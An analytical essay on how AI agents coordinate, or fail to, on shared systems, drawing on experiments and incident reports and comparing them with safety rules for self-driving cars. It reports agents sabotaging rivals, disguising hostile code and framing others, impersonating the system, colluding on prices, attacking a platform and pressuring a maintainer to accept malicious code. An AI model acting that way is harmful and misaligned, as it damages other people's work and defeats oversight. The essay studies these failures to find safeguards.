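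Pushing hard also doesn't seem to give a model more influence. *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a questionnaire to score how far models preferred persuading others to accommodating them. In Werewolf games with random roles, the models that leaned more toward persuading won 40% to 51% of the time, and those that leaned more toward accommodating won 54% to 57%. The models' scores were close together, and the models differed in many other ways, so this preference may not explain the difference in win rates.

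Accommodating models did especially well as werewolves, winning 45% of games in two line-ups, while persuasive werewolves won 10% in two others. A werewolf that goes along with the group attracts less attention. These games had no Jester, though, a player who wins by being voted out. A werewolf that goes along with the villagers' suspicions of a Jester would help the Jester win.

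## Claude agents with conflicting tasks on one server

Unlike Werewolf players, who know from the start that some of the others are enemies, AI agents that share a computer may have to find out who else is using it, what the others want and how they are treating one another. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes such an experiment with several of the company's Claude models. Three copies of the same model each had their own virtual machine (a simulated computer) and could also control a fourth, which ran a program written in Python. One copy was assigned to rewrite the program in Rust, another in Go and the third in TypeScript, and none of them was told about the others.

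At most one of them could succeed. Anthropic let each episode run for four hours and ran 120 episodes per model.

### How the conflicts ended

With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other. They shut down each other's programs, disabled each other's accounts and disguised hostile code.

Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four types. A conflict ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a way to resolve it. Conflicts still unsettled after four hours made up the fourth type.

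Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of episodes (about 118 of 120), and Sonnet 5 had the next-highest share. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview mostly settled within two hours. In many of the truces, the agents left written apologies, removed their hostile code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in.

The truce figure includes some episodes in which Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 agents first locked the others out, then reversed this and made peace. Anthropic concludes that models that are better at carrying out tasks aren't necessarily better at coordinating, and may resort to force sooner.

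Deciding whether to stop is also harder with three agents than with two. If agent A stops, B and C may keep fighting, leaving the server no more usable than before. How much stopping helps therefore depends partly on how B and C will treat each other.

### Disguising one agent's work as another's

An Opus 4.6 agent working on the Rust version planned to have its program identify itself as the TypeScript version, to get past a guard program the TypeScript agent was running. For this plan, the Rust agent only has to expect the guard to spare the TypeScript agent's own work. That is a prediction about how the TypeScript agent will react to the Rust agent's program, so it isn't a prediction about how third parties, here the TypeScript and Go agents, will react to each other.

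The disguise also protects A from C, but only if C is gentler with B's work than with A's, perhaps because B and C have made peace. If C removes everything that isn't its own, A gains nothing against C by looking like B.

Some agents also disguised hostile code as another agent's. Suppose A damages C's work, and C has a 90% chance of striking back at A if C blames A, but only a 30% chance if C blames B. Framing B then cuts A's risk by 60 percentage points. A gains further if B retaliates against C, because A's two rivals then weaken each other. If C would lock everyone out after any attack, framing B makes no difference.

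An agent that foresaw all this would be predicting how the others would react to one another in order to exploit them. However, the Opus 4.6 reasoning that Anthropic quotes mentions only the guard program, not how the TypeScript and Go agents were getting along. Agents also disguise themselves when there is no third party to fool or blame. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) put two agents on one computing cluster, and in ten messages an agent impersonated the system to make the other cancel its jobs.

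### A contest that all three could accept

In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents settled the conflict by proposing to test how well the program performed in each language and keep the best version. In the episode that Anthropic quotes, the Rust agent wanted a criterion that everyone could verify. It also expected Rust to win, and reminded itself not to look as if it was choosing measures for that reason. The Go and TypeScript agents eventually gave up control of the code.

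Proposing such a contest makes sense only if both rivals are likely to accept. A can't just multiply their separate chances of accepting, because their answers may depend on each other. For example, B gains little from a contest that C ignores. A could make acceptance more likely by choosing a test whose result everyone can check, because B would then have less need to trust C.

The Rust agent anticipated what would seem fair to the others and used that foresight both to settle the conflict and to gain an advantage, by looking for a fair-seeming test that it would win. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a critical reply to Anthropic, points out that two of the three users lost what they had asked for. At least two would have lost under any outcome, but the agents made a choice that belonged to the users. A high truce rate shows that the agents stopped fighting,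 but they may still have failed the users who gave them their tasks.

### The flooded job queue

In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents managed job queues for a system with limited capacity. When they had no other way to coordinate, they flooded the system with programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

This looks like a failure to anticipate what everyone else would do, but an agent with perfect foresight might have behaved in the same way. Suppose the system accepts K jobs, chosen at random from R requests. An agent that sends r of those requests can expect to get

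K × r / R

jobs accepted. If ten agents send equal numbers, each gets 10% of the places. An agent that doubles its requests while the others carry on as before gets 2/11, or about 18%, and one that holds back gets less than 10%. Foreseeing the flood gives an agent no reason to stay out of it. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) describes the same trap for AI assistants that share a service with limited capacity.

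But the agents were copies of one another, so whatever leads one to double its requests will probably lead the rest to do the same. If all ten double, each still gets a 10% share, and the system has twice the load. Their choices match only because they share a model, though, so one agent's restraint wouldn't make the others slow down. They would need to agree on a limit, which is hard without a way to communicate.

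A smaller mishap is better evidence that the agents lacked foresight. When 30 agents started building a game at the same time, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. An agent that expected this could easily have avoided the clash by adding its own name to the branch name.

### Sellers that matched prices

Anthropic also had groups of three to eight agents sell the same product. All paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still used the public list of offers to match one another's prices to the penny.

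Suppose three sellers, A, B and C, buy at 10, sell at 13 and share 30 customers equally, so each earns 30 a round. If A cuts its price to 12 and wins every customer, it earns 60 that round. If B and C then match the cut, each seller earns 20 a round, and A has lost its extra profit after three more rounds. A can foresee this by predicting how each rival will react to A. But if B would undercut A and C would then undercut B, A also needs to predict how its rivals will react to each other, because its small cut could start a price war that wipes out everyone's profit.

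The sellers may not have made any such forecast, since their prices would also match if they simply copied the lowest listed price. Matching prices don't prove collusion either, because fierce competition would also bring identical sellers to the same price. That price would be close to the wholesale cost, however, so the important measure is how far above cost the matched prices stayed.

Other models may be worse at coordinating silently. *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026) tested seven models on conflicts over which agent should take which goal, and found that success depended strongly on the model. But 82% of those conflicts involved only two agents, so most had no third party.

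### Does foresight explain the truces?

Anthropic suspects that agents are better able to settle their conflicts when they foresee how others will react and use this to decide what to do, and when they have the judgement to stop and defer to a human in ambiguous situations. It blames the escalation by Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 on their repeated failure to consider the other agents' goals.

Some evidence fits this explanation. Agents that made peace often recognised that the others had conflicting instructions and weren't simply hostile. But the planned disguise shows that an Opus 4.6 agent could anticipate a rival's response when doing so helped its own task. A Mythos Preview agent foresaw an endless fight over the server and treated it as a possible reason to lock the others out, even though it recognised that this might harm real colleagues.

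Anthropic didn't ask the agents to forecast what the others would do, so nobody knows whether Mythos 5 predicted better than Opus 4.6. The agents in each episode were also identical, which makes prediction unusually easy, because one agent can guess how a second will treat a third by considering what it would do in the second's place.

Identical agents are also equally inclined to cooperate. If each of three agents independently has a 70% chance of agreeing to stop fighting, all three will agree in 34% of episodes. If a new model raises each agent's chance to 99%, all three will agree in 97% of episodes, even if the agents are no better at forecasting. A short LessWrong post, *patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, guesses that Anthropic deliberately trained Mythos 5 to cooperate. Such training could produce the truces without making the model better at predicting others.

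Anthropic also concludes that temperament matters. It says all its models understand in the abstract that sources have their own incentives and that a consensus can be wrong, but they lack "a disposition to act on that knowledge without prompting". This remark is mainly about whom to believe. In one of the tests behind it, groups of four agents had to choose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and facts that were each known to only one member favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time and other models' groups 17% to 36%, while a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. An agent that foresaw the others reinforcing one another's mistake would have had good reason to press its own evidence. But the test can't show whether the agents failed to foresee this or foresaw it and kept quiet.

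### Recognising a conflict and acting on it

Research on other shared systems gives stronger evidence that agents can recognise a problem and still not act on it. *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 17 models tasks that needed a resource another program was already using, such as disk space or a booked room. In 44.5% of runs, the agent completed its task and the other program failed. Agents deliberately interfered in 68.5% of the runs where they explicitly recognised the conflict, compared with 36.1% of those where they didn't.

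This doesn't mean that recognising a conflict causes interference, since an agent usually has to notice an obstacle before it can deliberately remove it. When Xie and colleagues asked agents to avoid affecting existing work, deliberate interference fell by about 7 percentage points, while recognition of the conflict rose by only about 1. The test involved no third party, though, and the existing task was an ordinary program that couldn't negotiate or retaliate.

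In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that each served a different person. In one setting, 4 to 16 agents shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other agents' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per episode, Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times, and Opus 5 agents never did. But Opus 5 teams still coordinated poorly, achieving 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% when a single Opus 5 agent served everyone.

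In another setting, agents tried to get urgent patients seen at a fully booked clinic. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, Opus 5 agents didn't always book an appointment in time. In 57% of these failures, the agent handling the case had every relevant fact by its last action, so most of them weren't due to missing information. Firmer instructions, including one to insist on a same-day visit, raised Opus 5's success rate across all the clinic scenarios from 70.5% to 95.3%. The instructions may have cleared up a misunderstanding about which alternatives were acceptable.

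Being in a group can itself make agents less inclined to act. Jones (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found that agents in teams were less likely than agents working alone to check for safety failures, and more likely to ignore or deflect responsibility for problems. This safety gap showed no clear trend with capability. Making one agent responsible for safety restored single-agent behaviour.

Incentives also affect whether agents harm one another. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) varied agents' incentives while keeping their tools, permissions and task the same. It traces harm to three conditions together: the agent gains when a rival does worse, it can see that it is losing, and a permitted action would turn the rival's lead into its own. Anthropic's server nearly met all three, so an agent could have foreseen its rivals' reactions and still attacked. But every Claude model faced the same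 incentives, so incentives can't explain why Mythos 5 made peace much more often than Opus 4.6.

### What a better test would change

No other group appears to have repeated the server experiment. *The Agents Called a Truce* notes that Anthropic published no formal paper or code, tested only Claude models, and deliberately gave the agents incompatible tasks and full control of the server. The 98% figure therefore describes how Mythos 5 ends such conflicts and doesn't measure how often they arise in ordinary use.

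Other companies' models might behave very differently. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Gemini agents made 222 of the 273 attempts to interfere with the other agent or subvert the task in some other way. If agents from different companies shared a server, each would also be less able to predict the others from what it would do itself.

Two changes to the instructions could help show whether the agents' conflicts come from poor foresight or from little inclination to stop. In some runs, researchers could tell Opus 4.6 agents what the others had been asked to do, without advising them how to respond. In other runs, they could ask the agents to avoid harming anyone's work, without revealing the others' tasks. If the information alone produced truces, the agents had probably been failing to understand one another, but if only the request did, they had probably not been inclined to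 stop.

Testing third-party prediction would take one more change, like the one suggested for Austria in Diplomacy. Researchers could show A a record in which B and C either agreed or refused to stop fighting. If A took account of how B and C relate to each other, it might join the truce in the first case and call for a human in the second.

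## Safety rules for cars and for groups of AI agents

A driver who always keeps enough distance to stop doesn't have to predict what the car in front will do. Rules like this could spare an agent from predicting how others will react to one another, whether on a road or on a shared server. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed a set of such rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

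The three, who worked at the driving-technology company Mobileye, started from the fact that no car can avoid every accident. On a busy motorway, a car surrounded by others can't stop one of them from hitting it. RSS therefore aims only to ensure that a car never causes an accident and makes up for reasonable mistakes by others. It turns five common-sense rules into mathematics: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't take the right of way unless others give it, take care where you can't see far, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

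### The following distance

Suppose car A follows car B. RSS allows for B suddenly braking at a rate of up to a_ahead. A takes a time ρ to react, may be accelerating at a_acc until then, and afterwards brakes at a_own or harder. If their speeds are v_A and v_B, the smallest safe gap is

d = v_A × ρ + ½ × a_acc × ρ² + (v_A + a_acc × ρ)² / (2 × a_own) − v_B² / (2 × a_ahead),

or zero if this comes out negative. The first two terms are the distance A covers while reacting, and the third is the distance it needs to brake. The last term is the distance B covers while braking, which A can subtract because B keeps moving forward until it stops.

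For example, suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). A reacts in half a second, might accelerate at 2 m/s² in that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s². B can brake at up to 8 m/s². The safe gap is 10 + 0.25 + 55.125 − 25, or about 40.4 metres.

If the gap becomes smaller than this, A must start braking within its reaction time and continue until the gap is safe again. The proof that A never hits B starts with A at a safe distance. A can't hit B without first coming too close, and once it is too close, the required braking either restores the safe gap or stops A in time. The same argument then applies to whatever happens next. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed the following-distance rule with KeYmaera X, a program that checks mathematical proofs about moving systems. Such a proof doesn't establish that real drivers will stay within the assumed limits.

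### How the rule replaces prediction

The rule limits how hard B may brake for any reason, such as a third car, C, or a red light. As long as B brakes no harder than 8 m/s², a gap of 40.4 metres is enough however B reacts to C, and A doesn't need to know that C exists.

A can therefore check its distance from each road user separately. Each check gives a maximum acceleration, and A does not exceed the lowest. With 20 others nearby, A makes 20 checks and ignores the 190 pairs among the others. RSS has a similar rule for sideways distance, and two cars are in danger only if they are too close in both directions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that if every car on a road with parallel lanes follows these rules, none will collide.

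This works only because the RSS rules were chosen to avoid conflicting demands. Suppose RSS also required a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind. Car A might then have to speed up for the car behind and brake for the car ahead. To resolve the conflict, it would have to consider all the cars together, which takes much more computing and a different kind of proof. Junctions and merges can create such conflicts even under the actual rules, so RSS adds rules about who has priority.

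### When the car ahead hits something

If B crashes into C, B can stop much faster than its brakes would allow. The table shows how this changes the gap A needs, assuming the crash doesn't push C forward.

| What happens to B | Distance B still travels | Gap A needs |
|---|---|---|
| It brakes at 8 m/s² | 25 m | 40.4 m |
| It hits a stationary vehicle 15 m ahead | 15 m | 50.4 m |
| It stops dead at once | 0 m | 65.4 m |

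If A has left a gap of only 40.4 metres and B stops instantly, A could hit B at about 14 metres per second (51 km/h) in the worst case under the rule. If A instead holds its speed while reacting and then brakes at 8 m/s², it needs only 35 metres and stops in time. The cautious assumption about A's braking therefore gives some protection, but the rule no longer guarantees that A will avoid hitting B.

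If every driver followed RSS, B would never hit C. A can safely ignore how B treats C only because it assumes that both behave properly, so prediction becomes useful when they don't. In the second row, C is stationary 15 metres ahead of B, which needs 25 metres to stop. By comparing these distances, A can start slowing down before B brakes.

The last of the five rules deals partly with other people's mistakes. If B breaks the rules and endangers A, A must take evasive action, provided that this doesn't break its duties to anyone else. A plans the manoeuvre using what Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call a "naive prediction", in which B keeps its current acceleration, or brakes to a stop if it is already slowing. This prediction leaves out any reaction B might have to C, such as swerving to avoid it. The duty also begins only when A and B are dangerously close to each other. In the Cruise crash,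 the first danger was between the Nissan and the pedestrian, so a car that waited until one of them endangered it would have lost valuable time.

### The cost of worst-case caution

A could always leave 65.4 metres, but if every car did this, a lane would carry about 36% fewer cars. With cars 4.5 metres long travelling at 20 metres per second, a lane carries about 1,600 cars an hour when the gaps are 40.4 metres and about 1,030 when they are 65.4 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that treating every car ahead as if it were standing still would prevent a normal flow of traffic.

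RSS's designers also reject a rule under which a car must never make others adjust to it. A car changing lanes would have to wait for a gap large enough that nobody behind had to slow down, and it could get stuck, much like the robots that freeze in crowds. RSS instead relies on other drivers to respond reasonably, and its designers want regulators to decide how much braking and accelerating a car may assume they will do.

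Prediction could reduce this trade-off. A car could leave 40.4 metres in ordinary traffic and drop back gently whenever the vehicle ahead seemed likely to hit something. A false alarm would delay the car by a few seconds, and if the car failed to predict a real conflict, it would still have the ordinary gap. This is safer than letting a car follow more closely because it predicts that nothing will go wrong.

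### What IEEE 2846 assumes about other road users

In 2022 the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard on what a self-driving car's safety model must assume about other road users. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) explain in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* that these assumptions are limits on how road users can reasonably be expected to move, such as a maximum speed or rate of braking. A movement matters only if it could bring the road user closer to the self-driving car, such as a car in the next lane moving sideways or a car directly ahead braking hard.

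A conflict between B and C therefore matters only through the limits on how each can move. Certad and colleagues estimated these limits from drone recordings of a German university campus. They found 4,416 cases of a pedestrian alongside a car on a parallel path, and derived a limit of 0.22 metres per second for sideways movement. When several people walked together, they chose to treat each person as a separate case, which the standard may not require.

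A pedestrian who jumps out of a cyclist's way can easily move faster than that. A car travelling at 10 metres per second takes about 1.9 seconds to stop if it reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 m/s². In that time, a pedestrian moving at the limit covers 0.4 metres, but one who jumps aside at 2 metres per second could cover almost 4. If the car never allowed for those 4 metres, it would have no margin for a pedestrian dodging a cyclist, but if it always did, it could hardly pass a busy pavement without slowing down.

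Designers could raise the limit only when a cyclist is heading for the pedestrian, which would bring third-party prediction into the safety model. Such a check would fit naturally in a companion document, IEEE (2024), which covers how to choose values that suit the situation and update them as it changes. IEEE has also extended the standard to more scenarios and types of road user, but this won't necessarily help with third parties if each scenario still covers only how a road user might approach the car.

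### The new UN and national rules

In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). There are two regulations because some countries approve vehicles before sale, while others, including the US, let manufacturers certify their own. One is a technical regulation that each country can choose to write into its own law. The other, UN Regulation No. 185, sets common terms for approving vehicles. Countries have six months from 30 July to object to Regulation No. 185 (United Nations, 2026), so it can't take effect before the end of January 2027.

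*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, quotes several requirements from the draft technical regulation. The system's driving "shall not cause a collision", and the system must detect and respond to events "relevant to its performance" of the driving task. The draft sets no numerical standards for either requirement. None of the quoted requirements mentions conflicts between other road users. A regulator could treat an impending collision between two other road users as a relevant event, but a manufacturer might answer that its car didn't cause the collision and had no duty to anticipate it.

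According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the UN rules rely more on safety cases, company safety procedures and monitoring on the road than on pass/fail tests. In a safety case, the manufacturer argues, with evidence, that its system is free from unreasonable risk. The system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* lets manufacturers explain how they apply that comparison and recommends no particular method. A manufacturer could therefore choose a model driver who notices a conflict between two other drivers early, or one who reacts only after they collide.

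The rules also forbid a car from being so cautious that it unreasonably disrupts traffic. A British proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) clarifies that a car may still make others adjust their speed, such as when it joins from a slip road or waits to turn. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues took a similar position.

National rules leave similar room for interpretation. The EU's rules, published on EUR-Lex, require manufacturers to document that their systems pose no unreasonable risk to passengers or other road users. This requirement could cover a car that ignores a developing crash nearby, but it doesn't require manufacturers to look for such behavior. China's representative told the UN working party that the country's regulation builds on the UN draft and adds more detail. The US has no federal regulation for automated driving. Its road safety regulator, NHTSA,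 asked for public comments on the UN draft in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) and has since begun to update its voluntary guidance.

The UN's experts are working on revisions, and the agenda for their meeting in The Hague on 7–11 December, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, includes interactions with other road users. They could add a test in which two other road users come into conflict near the car. A behavioural test would be especially useful for "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to decisions. Japan has warned the UN group that the reasons for such a system's decisions are much harder to trace, according to documents on GlobalAutoRegs. Exponent could identify the gap in Cruise's software because the software had a separate predictor and planner.

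Monitoring cars on the road could also help, but the obvious measures concern the car's own distance from others. In a European Commission study listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving fairly well, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is partly because cars must get close before they collide. To monitor third-party prediction, companies would have to record how soon their cars slowed after two other road users came into conflict.

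### Safe agents in unsafe groups

Under RSS, a whole road is safe if each pair of cars is safe. Nobody has proved anything comparable for groups of LLM agents, which can take far more kinds of action than cars can. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues at Australia's Gradient Institute warn that agents that are safe individually can be unsafe together. They describe six ways in which such groups fail. One is "deficient theory of mind", when agents make wrong assumptions about what other agents know, want or will do.

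Scoring agents' predictions of one another can directly measure this failure. Each agent states how likely the others are to take certain actions, and the organisation running them compares these forecasts with what happens. Reid and colleagues consider systems in which one organisation controls every agent, so that organisation could require all of them to make forecasts.

How the organisation asks the question matters. In one of Reid and colleagues' examples, a human resources (HR) agent handles a new employee while an IT agent sets up computer access and a finance agent sets up pay. Suppose IT is late for 20% of new employees, and finance is late for exactly the same ones. An HR agent that always gives finance a 20% chance of being late is right on average but misses the link between the two delays.

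A simple score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting late as 1 and on time as 0. The HR agent's error is (0.2 − 1)², or 0.64, when IT is late and 0.2², or 0.04, when IT is on time, for an average of 0.16. If the organisation asks for separate forecasts for IT being late and IT being on time, an agent that understands the link can answer 100% and 0%, with zero error. If the organisation asks only for an overall forecast in advance, that agent's best answer is also 20%, so both agents get the same score.

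The organisation should also hide the forecasts from the other agents, which might act to make them come true. Rewarding accuracy is risky because an agent might improve its score by pushing others towards what it predicted. An accurate forecast also doesn't guarantee good behaviour, as the server conflicts showed.

### Lessons from recent incidents

*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026), by the Cooperative AI Foundation's research strategist, reviews three cases in which groups of agents caused harm or tried to. In the first, OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. In the second, copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 pressured a volunteer to accept malicious code into an open-source project. In the third, hackers split a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks for different Claude agents.

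These groups might not have been safer if their agents had been better at predicting one another. Some of the OpenAI agents continued the attack partly because their peers were taking part, and they used techniques that the others had shared. An agent that can predict what its peers will do may be better at secretly cooperating with them. In the spying campaign, any one agent's task could look innocent, so someone had to consider the tasks together to see the danger.

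Anderson recommends monitoring agents with models other than their own, ideally from a different family, because the same thing can mislead many copies of one model at once. He also criticises current safety tests for hardly measuring what groups of agents can do or are inclined to do. OpenAI had switched off its monitoring during the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, so that case doesn't show how well monitoring would have worked.

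Training agents to cooperate could also backfire. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under a coordinating agent made them more willing to defer to others, which may have helped the attack spread. But when Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, the model began lying and forming cartels in a simulated business competition. Anderson therefore argues that developers have to balance the benefits of cooperation against the risks of collusion and conflict.

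Who can put safeguards in place depends on who controls the agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three settings in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government. In the first, one organisation runs every agent and can change the whole system. In the second, several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, and none can change the whole system alone. In the third, agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. The study advises organisations to identify their setting before deciding whether to deploy agents and which controls to use. It makes no policy recommendations to governments, but it identifies risks that no existing organisation can deal with.

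### Safeguards that don't need prediction

Some safeguards work even if no agent can predict what the others will do. A limit on how many requests each agent may send would have prevented the flood in Anthropic's job-queue experiment. If the system enforced the limit, agents would gain nothing by trying to outdo one another. A naming protocol would have prevented the clash over branch names.

A protocol can prevent agents from sabotaging each other without resolving their disagreement. On the shared server, a lock that let only one agent at a time change the program would have made much of the sabotage impossible, but someone would still have had to choose between the three languages.

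Agents can also use reputation instead of prediction. If A can see that B has often broken its promises to C, A can avoid plans that depend on B's promises without working out B's motives. This requires reliable identities, and Reid and colleagues list identity standards for agents among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies need to fill. The Mythos 5 copies in Anderson's review used GitHub accounts that other agents had created, which would make any record of who did what misleading.

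An agent that stops to ask a person has to notice a conflict, but doesn't have to predict how it will end. This suits agents on a server better than cars, because a program can often wait an hour for an answer, while a car can't wait in the middle of a junction. Asking also takes up people's time. If 1,000 agents each ask one question an hour and each answer takes three minutes, the organisation needs 50 people answering full time.

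Other safeguards depend on foresight, such as proposing a truce that B and C will both accept, or slowing down before a crash in the next lane. The designer of even a simple limit or lock has to foresee the conflict it is meant to prevent. For example, regulators who set the braking limits in RSS have to judge how hard drivers will brake, including when they react to one another. No one can impose the same limit or lock on every agent on the open internet, so an agent there has to rely more on its own predictions or deal with strangers as little as possible.
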